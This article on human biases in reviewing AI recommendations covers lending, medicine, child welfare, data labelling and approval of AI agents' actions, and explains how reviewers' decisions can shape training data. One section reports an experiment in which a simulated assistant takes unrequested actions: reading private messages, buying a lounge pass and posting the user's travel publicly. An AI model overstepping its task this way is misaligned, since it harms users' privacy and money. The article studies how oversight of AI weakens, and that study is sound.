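# Human biases in reviewing AI recommendations and their effect on training

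## How a person reviews an AI recommendation, and what counts as a bias

Many organisations let an AI system recommend a decision but leave the final decision to a person. A radiologist accepts or dismisses a mark that software has put on a scan. A judge reads a risk score before setting bail, a loan officer sees a model's assessment before granting credit, and a contract worker corrects labels that a model has filled in. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for leaving the decision to a person: the law can hold a human expert to account but not an algorithm, and the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight where the stakes are high.

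Developers often train the next version of the system on reviewers' approvals, refusals and corrections, so a reviewer's habits of mind can end up in the model. Psychologists have described many such habits, and four bear directly on reviewing: automation bias, anchoring, availability and risk aversion. Telling whether any of them has distorted an answer requires an idea of what the answer would have been without it. A loan application is a simple case to start with.

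### One loan application, from recommendation to record

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. Its AI model draws on more than 20,000 variables and produces a report that recommends granting or denying the loan, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer reads the report, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and files it. The officer can change any of the terms. For 61% of the loans that officers granted in 2024, the AI had recommended denial. (The figure covers granted loans only, so it does not give the overall rate at which officers overrule the model.)

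Approving a recommendation is therefore different from approving a loan. An officer who grants a loan against the AI's advice has rejected its recommendation. The difference matters for fairness. In the lending cases of *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), changing an uncertain "deny" into a loan is the override most likely to help under-represented applicants, while an override in the other direction can leave protected groups worse off than if the model had decided alone.

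Whatever the AI recommended, the review can end in four ways:

| | The recommendation is correct | The recommendation is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves it | right approval | wrong approval (over-reliance) |
| The reviewer rejects or changes it | wrong rejection (under-reliance) | right rejection |

A recommendation to grant a loan is correct if the borrower would repay it. If the officer refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether the borrower would have repaid, so that outcome is missing from the data. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

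The file also contains little evidence of why the officer agreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), following a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues, counts a case as over-reliance only if the person first reached the right answer alone and then gave it up for the AI's wrong one. An officer who would have granted the loan anyway may not have relied on the AI. Few working systems collect that first judgment, so most records can't be used to distinguish reliance on the AI from independent agreement with it.

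Several kinds of review record can be used to train a model. The simplest is a yes/no decision. An edit, such as lowering a recommended loan amount, also records the direction and size of the correction. Reviewers of chatbots often give ratings (a score for one answer) or comparisons (which of two answers is better). Errors of judgment can affect any of these records, but how they distort what the model learns depends on the type of record.

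### How sure the reviewer should be

Suppose the AI recommends granting the loan, and let p be the probability that the recommendation is correct, given everything the officer knows. Take rejection as the zero point. A right approval then gains G and a wrong one loses L, so approving has an expected value of

pG − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero when pG exceeds (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (L + G).

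The right-hand side is the approval threshold. If a good loan earns 1 unit and a bad one loses 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. At p = 0.9 approval gains 0.5 units on average, and at p = 0.7 it loses 0.5.

L should include every consequence of a mistake. For bank lending, *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) lists regulatory penalties, damage to reputation and breaches of fair-lending rules as well as financial losses. If these increase L from 4 to 9, the threshold rises to 0.9.

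When the AI recommends denial, approving a correct recommendation saves 4 units and approving an incorrect one forgoes 1, so the reviewer should approve if the chance that the denial is correct is above 0.2. This threshold follows from the same rule as the one for approvals, which is to lend only if the chance of repayment is above 0.8. Requiring equal certainty for both kinds of recommendation would therefore be a mistake.

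The formula comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* recounts how the physicians Pauker and Kassirer asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the answer as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula, with B in place of G and H in place of L. *When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?* applies the rule to accepting a claim as true, which is closer to what a reviewer does. The more the benefit outweighs the harm, the less certainty is needed to accept the claim.

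### Ability and threshold

The officer doesn't know the value of p, so she has to estimate it from the application and the interview. She can fail in two separate ways. She may be poor at telling good recommendations from bad ones, or she may tell them apart well enough but set the wrong threshold for accepting them.

Signal detection theory, a theory of how people pick out signals from noise, measures these two faults separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it for people who check AI outputs. Picture each recommendation leaving the officer with an impression of how sound it is. Correct recommendations leave a stronger impression on average than incorrect ones, but the two spreads overlap, like two bell curves side by side. She approves whatever lies above some cut-off. Let H be the share of correct recommendations that she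 approves and F the share of incorrect ones that she approves. With z as the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The first quantity, d′, is ability: the distance between the two curves, with 0 meaning that she cannot tell them apart. The second, c, locates the cut-off. Zero is neutral, a negative value leans towards approval and a positive one towards rejection. The textbooks call c "response bias", but a lean in either direction may be exactly right. If q is the share of the AI's recommendations that are correct, and the curves have equal width, the best cut-off is

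c = ln[(L/G) × (1 − q)/q] / d′.

Take 100 recommendations to grant, of which 90 are correct, with G = 1 and L = 4 as before. Four reviewers would do as follows (rounded figures):

| Reviewer | Correct ones approved (of 90) | Incorrect ones approved (of 10) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| d′ = 1, neutral cut-off (c = 0) | 62.2 | 3.1 | 49.9 |
| d′ = 1, best cut-off (c = −0.81) | 81.5 | 6.2 | 56.6 |
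| d′ = 2, best cut-off (c = −0.41) | 82.8 | 2.8 | 71.8 |

The reviewer with the neutral cut-off stops seven of the ten bad loans but also turns away 28 good borrowers, so the lender earns slightly less than if she had accepted every AI recommendation. Moving her cut-off raises the lender's earnings by about 7 units, and doubling her ability adds another 15.

Berger and colleagues examined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to predicting rearrest. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer and was right, people switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80%. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means people were poor at telling right recommendations from wrong ones and leaned markedly towards rejecting them. This lean lowered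 their accuracy, because they were right in about 52% of these disputes and would have been right in roughly 62% if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

Results varied widely around the average from task to task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, and Berger and colleagues calculate that simply accepting more advice would have removed most of the problem. In judging the sentiment of book reviews, people scored 88% and the AI 84%. People's cut-off for accepting advice on that task was already close to neutral, so only getting better at telling right advice from wrong would have helped much.

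The same split appears in lending. A researcher interviewed in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reported that too much disagreement with a loan algorithm made decisions worse, and that overrides helped mainly when evaluators had noticed the algorithm contradicting itself. Noticing a contradiction is part of the ability to detect errors, whereas general suspicion moves the cut-off for overriding the algorithm.

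### When an error is a bias

A wrong approval alone does not show bias. The third reviewer in the table does as well as her ability allows and still approves six bad recommendations out of ten. Following an adviser who is usually right is sensible, and signal detection theory accounts for this. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the optimal human uses two cut-offs, one for cases where the system raised an alert and a stricter one for cases where it did not.

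A bias is a tendency to err in the same direction, so that the errors do not average out over many cases. A decision is an error if it differs from the best one the reviewer could have made given the stakes and the information available at the time, regardless of how the case later turned out.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the AI's recommendation and the person's own first answer, and picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies if she sides with the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would. Guo and colleagues then calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to side with the AI exactly as often as the person did. The difference between the ideal decision-maker's unrestricted and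 restricted scores is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. The difference between the restricted score and the person's actual score is the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with AI help. Participants sided with the AI too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this lowered their scores very little. They lost much more by misjudging which questions to accept its answer on. The main estimate of the ideal score is an upper bound, so it exaggerates the room for improvement, but Guo and colleagues report the same conclusions from a more cautious estimate.

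Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) use a similar standard in *Calibrated Coarsening*, and their experiment gives unusually clear evidence that people misuse the information they have. They asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to judge applications and paid them $0.10 for each correct decision. Every correct decision paid the same, so the right threshold was a 50% risk. Some participants saw the AI's risk score as a probability, while others learned only whether it was above or below 50%. The second group had strictly less information but was 4 percentage points more accurate. More information could not make someone less accurate if they used probabilities perfectly and without effort. Part of the gap may come from the effort of interpreting a score, and the result does not show that any one bias caused it.

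A shift in someone's cut-off, meaning how much evidence they require before saying yes, also needs scrutiny before it is called a bias. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. People who saw AI recommendations, which were right 70% of the time, required less evidence to say the theme was present than people who worked unaided, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity (d′). Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. But they measured the cut-off for saying the theme was present, not for accepting the AI's advice, and the unaided group's cut-off was very strict (c of about 1.2). Moving 0.2 to 0.3 towards neutral could be an improvement, depending on how harmful each kind of error is. The shift does change the mix of errors, and anyone who trained a model on those answers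 would get the new mix without seeing any change in the accuracy figures.

Some researchers reject the payoff standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, hold that a person who accepts everything an accurate system suggests is only complying, however good the results. The disagreement is smaller if "information" includes what the reviewer could easily have found out. A loan officer who is on a call with the applicant and asks no questions has ignored available evidence, and she has departed from the standard if the errors her questions would catch outweigh the effort of asking. Where there is nothing to check, accepting every recommendation loses the lender nothing, but the resulting record contains no human judgment for a model to learn from.

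A reviewer's stakes can also differ from her employer's. At the Chinese lender, officers added less profit to the AI's recommendations when they had granted fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. Such an officer may judge p well but have more to gain from a granted loan than her employer does. These are correlations, and the filed decision looks the same whether a quota or a misjudgment caused it.

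### The four biases

Automation bias is relying on an automated recommendation instead of checking it adequately. It lowers a reviewer's threshold for approval and, because the reviewer doesn't read the evidence, also makes them less able to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgment closer to the first value seen than the evidence warrants. For example, a loan officer who should cut an AI's proposed loan from 300,000 yuan to 150,000 may cut it only to 250,000, and her edit will look like a full correction. If she writes down her own figure before seeing the AI's, she can anchor on that instead and become more likely to reject the AI's figure. Researchers disagree about whether following an AI's advice counts as anchoring.

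Availability bias is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. One memorable default on a loan that the AI recommended can make a loan officer reject sound recommendations for weeks. The officer can also become too ready to accept recommendations after a long stretch without visible failures.

Risk aversion is preferring a safer option to a riskier one of equal or higher expected value. A reviewer can apply a demanding threshold without being risk-averse. With G = 1 and L = 4, refusing a loan at p = 0.75 is correct, but refusing at p = 0.85 is risk-averse, since approval would have gained 0.25 units on average. The direction of the bias depends on which answer feels safe. Refusing a loan usually feels safer than granting one, so risk aversion makes reviewers more likely to overrule recommendations to grant and to accept recommendations to deny. If reviewers would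 be blamed for overruling the AI, agreeing with it becomes the safe choice whether it recommends granting or denying.

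## Automation bias: approving without enough checking

Research on automation bias began with aircraft cockpits. By the 1990s, computers monitored engines and other systems and alerted pilots to problems. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka asked whether pilots still checked the instruments themselves. In a 1996 chapter, *Human decision makers and automated decision aids*, they argued that people tend to use a computer's alerts as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through.

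Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated system raised no alert. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both in an experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Participants did a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. Participants with the computer missed events that it failed to flag, and they did worse at monitoring than participants who had only the gauges. They also followed recommendations that conflicted with the gauges.

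Reviewers can make both commission and omission errors. A loan officer who approves a bad loan because the AI recommended it makes a commission error. If the software also flags suspicious documents and she reads only those, she makes an omission error when she misses a forged bank statement that it did not flag. An auditor could find the wrong approval on file, but the omission may leave no record because nobody asked her about the bank statement. A developer who treats unflagged documents as genuine will then train the next model on a forgery labeled as genuine.

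### Why people stop checking a reliable system

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), attributed both errors to where people direct their attention. Pilots and loan officers have several jobs to do at once and can't watch everything. While an aid is working well, checking its output against the raw data finds no problems, so people check less and spend the time on other work. This seems more sensible the longer the aid works without trouble. When the aid does fail, nobody is looking at the data that would reveal the failure. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the experiments they reviewed that this happens to experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice and instructions don't prevent it.

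They also described people who followed the aid even after looking at information that contradicted it, apparently without taking in what they had seen. A log showing that a reviewer opened a file is therefore weak evidence that she checked it.

If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, people should miss more of a system's errors when the system is consistently reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites supporting evidence from a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied.

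A more accurate AI can reduce the total number of wrong approvals even if its reviewer checks less carefully. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and its reviewer catches 60% of the errors. She approves four wrong recommendations in every 100. If the AI improves to 98% and she checks so much less carefully that she catches only 10% of the errors, she approves 1.8 in every 100. The lender is better off, but the reviewer now makes one useful correction in 500 cases instead of 30, so a model trained on her answers has much less to learn from.

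Checking less is not always a bias, because checking takes time. Let q be the share of recommendations that are correct, L the loss from a wrong approval, s the share of bad recommendations that a check would catch and k the cost of a check. If a check never leads to a wrong rejection, it is worth making when

k < (1 − q)sL.

With L = 4 and s = 0.6, a check is worth 0.24 units when the AI is right 90% of the time and 0.024 units when it is right 99% of the time. If the effort of checking is equivalent to 0.1 units, a check is worthwhile with the less accurate AI but not with the more accurate one. Under the payoff standard, automation bias means skipping checks that would have been worth the effort.

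The reviewer has to estimate q, and her own habits can mislead her. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and she checks half of its recommendations. In 100 cases she will catch three of the ten errors. If she forgets that she checked only half the cases and that her checks miss some errors, she will conclude that the AI is right 97% of the time. At that accuracy a check would be worth only 0.072 units, less than the 0.1 units it takes, so she stops checking and finds no more errors. She will then learn of her mistake only if she hears about a bad loan she approved.

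### Doctors who received wrong advice

Researchers measured automation bias in medicine well before the current generation of AI. *Automation bias: A systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators* (Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt, 2012) pooled comparable experiments on software that advises clinicians. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by a relative 26%, so doctors who got 20 cases in 100 wrong when working alone would get about 25 wrong with wrong advice. This figure applies only to cases in which the software errs, so the software could still help overall.

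Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, examined when the bias occurs. They found it in people who had only one task, usually a diagnosis in which checking the advice was complicated, although many researchers then believed that the bias required multitasking, as in a cockpit. Their evidence was thin, since only six of the 40 studies came from health care and few of the 40 tested whether people made significantly more errors with an automated aid than without it.

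In the best-known recent experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for every image, supposedly from an AI system but actually prepared by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

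When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% in the least experienced group, 25% in the middle group and 46% in the most experienced.

The gap between 80% and 20% overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions also raised the 80% figure. Every image came with a suggestion, and the radiologists did not record an answer before seeing it, so the experiment does not show how they would have done alone. Some may have abandoned a correct answer, while others would have been wrong anyway. A pathology experiment described in the next section did record first answers, and its participants gave up a correct answer for wrong AI advice in only 7% of cases.

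### An experiment on correcting AI-extracted figures

Data labelling is closer to training than hospital work is, because the reviewers' answers become a dataset. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three features of a labelling job make people check less. Its 2,784 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, each saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. A figure above each table gave the emissions of a particular type in a particular year, "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact written the figures by hand so that they could control where the errors fell, copying errors that a language model had made in earlier work.

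Participants were split at random along three lines, which gave eight groups:

- **Effort.** Half had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The others only had to mark it.
- **Early errors.** The AI's first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- **Bonus.** Half could win an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate 10%.

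Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, which were the same for everyone. Four had a wrong figure and three a correct one.

People who had seen three wrong figures approved and rejected the later ones at about the same rates as people who had seen three correct ones. The bonus had no reliable effect either. Neither result rules out the attention account. Three figures are a short history compared with months of working with the same system, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that ten tables may be too few for fatigue or changes in habit to show. The bonus was also a weak incentive, because it was small and nine in ten people would not receive it.

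People who had to make the extra effort of typing in a value rejected fewer of the AI's figures. They made more wrong approvals, as the researchers had expected, but also fewer wrong rejections. The paper's abstract emphasises the wrong approvals and presents the result as a loss of engagement, but overall accuracy was slightly higher in the group that had to type (68% against 66%, p = 0.028). Accuracy did not differ in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

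The arithmetic explains how both can be true. If U is the share of wrong figures that a participant approves and O is the share of correct figures that she rejects, her accuracy on the seven tables is

[4(1 − U) + 3(1 − O)] / 7.

The AI in the experiment was wrong on four figures in seven. At that error rate, if reviewers approve 3 percentage points more of the wrong figures, they have to reject 4 points fewer of the correct ones to keep accuracy level. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same two changes would raise accuracy by 3.3 points, because far more of the figures would be correct. Most organisations would not accept an error rate nearly as high as the experiment's in a working system, so the experiment may understate the benefit of making people justify a rejection. However, a wrong approval can do more harm than a wrong rejection, and accuracy counts them equally.

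In signal detection terms, the typing requirement seems mainly to have moved the cut-off towards approval. This could be due to laziness, or because a person who has to supply the right value must look for it and sometimes finds that the AI had it right. As training data, approvals would contain less information under the first explanation, while rejections would contain more under the second. Beck and colleagues' results do not settle which is correct.

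Many participants wrongly approved some figures because they lacked the knowledge to check them, so more attention would not have helped. Participants caught 82% of figures with a mistake such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or the wrong type of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the accounting rules. On one table, the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

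Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Some participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, and those with favourable views approved more wrong figures and were less accurate. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. Scepticism helped because four of the seven tables contained errors, and it would help less with a more accurate AI. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so something else about the sceptics could explain their results.

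Because the experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, it can show what makes people approve more or fewer suggestions, but not how many errors the suggestions caused.

### Cadets who resisted wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin did record people's first answers. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the easier rounds, participants could check it against the picture.

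In those rounds, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include trials in which the advice was right, so this error was impossible. For only the trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model predicts rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. On both measures, the cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

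Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools had spread widely. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, where guessing would give 50%. Following an adviser is reasonable for someone who is close to guessing. However, the difference remains after the model adjusts for practice scores.

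The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way, while the public changed theirs about as often in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, occurring in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as failing to follow correct advice, and they measure following by whether a person switched answers. The advice was correct about half the time, so the cadets should have had around 258 trials with correct advice. The reported count would mean they showed aversion in 229 of those, or nearly nine in ten. That is hard to believe of people who followed advice selectively, unless the count includes those who had already given the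 right answer and had no reason to switch.

The ten datasets of Berger and colleagues provide better evidence for the same conclusion. When participants disagreed with the AI, they gave in to wrong advice far less often than they rejected correct advice. Much of the research on automation bias measures only how often people accept wrong advice, so it can give the impression that people defer to machines more than they do. However, participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which most working reviewers don't have to do and which can itself make people rely on the AI less.

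### Child-welfare workers and the faulty scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault led to wrong recommendations. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker at the county's hotline decides whether to open an investigation. From August 2016, workers also saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from government records. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or above, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

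The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some of the inputs. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the scores the model should have shown and compared them with what workers did.

The workers took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. Before they had the tool, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for a flag, and afterwards 71%. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

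Workers were best at correcting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have been flagged whatever score the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. They therefore avoided many of the omission errors that could have occurred in these cases. But they clearly discounted scores that were too high only in the top risk band.

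"True score" here means the score the model would have produced without the fault, and the model itself could be wrong about a family. But later decisions suggest that the call workers had recognised signs of real need. After an investigation began, a social worker decided whether the family needed services. Among the investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those with scores that were too low received services, compared with 15% of the others.

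De-Arteaga and colleagues say the workers' circumstances probably explain these results. The workers heard the call and could still open the original records, which the fault had not altered. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a case without a score, which a worker who joined later might not know. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the faults did not affect cases at random and the researchers could not vary any of these conditions.

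The type of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where the answer already exists and someone could in principle find it, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where any adviser will sometimes be wrong and users see it fail. Screening a call involves both diagnosis and forecasting, because the worker has to establish what is happening in a home and predict what will happen next.

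### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, such as editing files, sending messages or making purchases. Many ask the user for approval before taking a step that could do damage. The user then reviews small recommendations, sometimes dozens in an hour, and most of them are harmless.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the approval rate under manual review at 97%. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default on several plans, and an automated classifier now screens the agent's actions for those users.

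An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show a bias, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. Anthropic says that most prompts probably are for safe, routine commands. A better test is how many dangerous commands people approve. According to the developer site Hyrax, Anthropic tested this and found that people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 89%. The share people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain this fall much better than a high share of safe commands would. However, Anthropic was using the comparison to justify a change to its product, so a replication by someone else would be stronger evidence.

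Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. It concludes that developers read plans carefully and approve individual commands by reflex. That may be true, but plans are also more open to disagreement. A user can reject a plan because she wants the work done differently, but she has little reason to reject a command to list the files in a folder.

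Programmers' accounts are consistent with both habit and a sensible decision to save effort. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

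But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. Several interviewees relaxed when the agent was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do little harm. This roughly fits the formula for checking, in which a lower L makes a check worth less. People may not do what they say, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher.

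Some of the checking also moves to another stage of the work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted the agent more often. Someone who lets an agent run and stops it when it goes wrong is still supervising it, but the automatic approvals don't record that supervision.

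An experiment on everyday tasks complicates the idea that too many prompts are the main problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions over a day. Eleven actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond what anyone had asked for, and included reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

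One group had to approve every action. For a second group, a model let eight safe actions through and asked about the other ten. The third group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day.

| How the group gave permission | Average number of prompts | Share of prompted excess actions approved |
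|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model asked about some actions | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Set its own rules first | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The people with the most prompts approved the smallest share of excess actions, but they should have approved the largest if only the number of prompts mattered. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, since the decline in Anthropic's test appeared over sessions of 50 prompts or more. That would not explain the high rate in the rule-setting group. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan did not test this.

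Part of the difference comes from who saw the prompts. For example, people who had chosen "never" for private data got no prompt about it, so the most cautious answers are missing from the third group's rate. Of all excess actions in that group, including those its rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60.4% went ahead, which is still well above 40.3%. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable.

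Some approvals of excess actions were not mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Without that item, the approval rates are 32% for the group that approved everything and 61% for the group that set rules. Yan classified actions by whether the task required them, not by whether the user would want them. No real money or private data was at stake.

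These figures describe what people did when a prompt appeared, but they do not show that a developer trained a model on the answers. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would train on the coding sessions of consumer subscribers who allow it, but it did not say in the announcement that it would treat a click on "approve" as a judgment that the action was good. Salerno and colleagues warn designers of permission systems against reading repeated approvals as a stable preference, because fatigue can produce the same clicks.

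## Anchoring: judgments pulled towards the recommendation

A reviewer who checks a recommendation carefully can still give an answer that is too close to it. This bias is called anchoring. In its best-known demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 that they had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They then asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and had them estimate the percentage by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

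The spin carried no information about the United Nations, so the two groups should have given much the same answers. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people start from the number in front of them and don't adjust far enough. According to later work summarised in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), this happens because adjusting takes effort and people tend to stop once they reach a plausible value. Someone who finds anything from 25% to 45% plausible would stop at 25% when adjusting up from 10 and at 45% when adjusting down from 65.

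People can also anchor on a number they have worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median answer was 512 when the problem began 1 × 2 × 3 and 2,250 when it began 8 × 7 × 6, probably because students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated.

Automation bias concerns how much a reviewer checks, while anchoring concerns how far she adjusts from the AI's recommendation. A loan officer who cuts the AI's proposed loan by too little may have read every document and noticed every problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) instead treats anchoring on an AI's output as one form of automation bias. The two are hard to tell apart in yes/no decisions, which allow no partial adjustment. Numerical estimates are more useful because they show how far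 the reviewer moved.

### How much weight the advice deserves

Researchers measure that movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the officer writes down 150,000 yuan, then sees the AI's figure of 300,000 and settles on 250,000. She has moved 100,000 yuan across a gap of 150,000, so her weight of advice is 0.67. The weight is 0 if she keeps her own figure, 1 if she adopts the AI's, and negative if she moves away from the AI's. It is undefined if her first figure is the same as the AI's.

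Very different habits can produce the same average weight. If ten officers each move halfway towards the AI's recommendation, their average weight is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 if five of them copy the AI and the other five ignore it.

Rosbach and colleagues list average weights from earlier research of about 0.3 for advice in general, 0.45 for advice from an algorithm and 0.54 for general practitioners who used an algorithm to assess cancer risk. Whether any of these weights is too high or too low depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are.

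Suppose that neither the officer nor the AI tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. Let v be the variance of the officer's errors, meaning the average of the squared errors, and let u be the variance of the AI's. If she gives the advice a weight of w, the variance of her final error is

(1 − w)²v + w²u.

This is smallest when its derivative, −2(1 − w)v + 2wu, equals zero, which gives

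best w = v / (v + u).

The table compares an accurate AI with an inaccurate one for an officer whose own error variance is 4. Lower numbers are better.

| Error variance of the final estimate | AI's variance is 1 | AI's variance is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer ignores the AI | 4 | 4 |
| Officer adopts the AI's figure | 1 | 16 |
| Officer gives it a weight of 0.5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Officer gives it the best weight | 0.8 (weight 0.8) | 3.2 (weight 0.2) |

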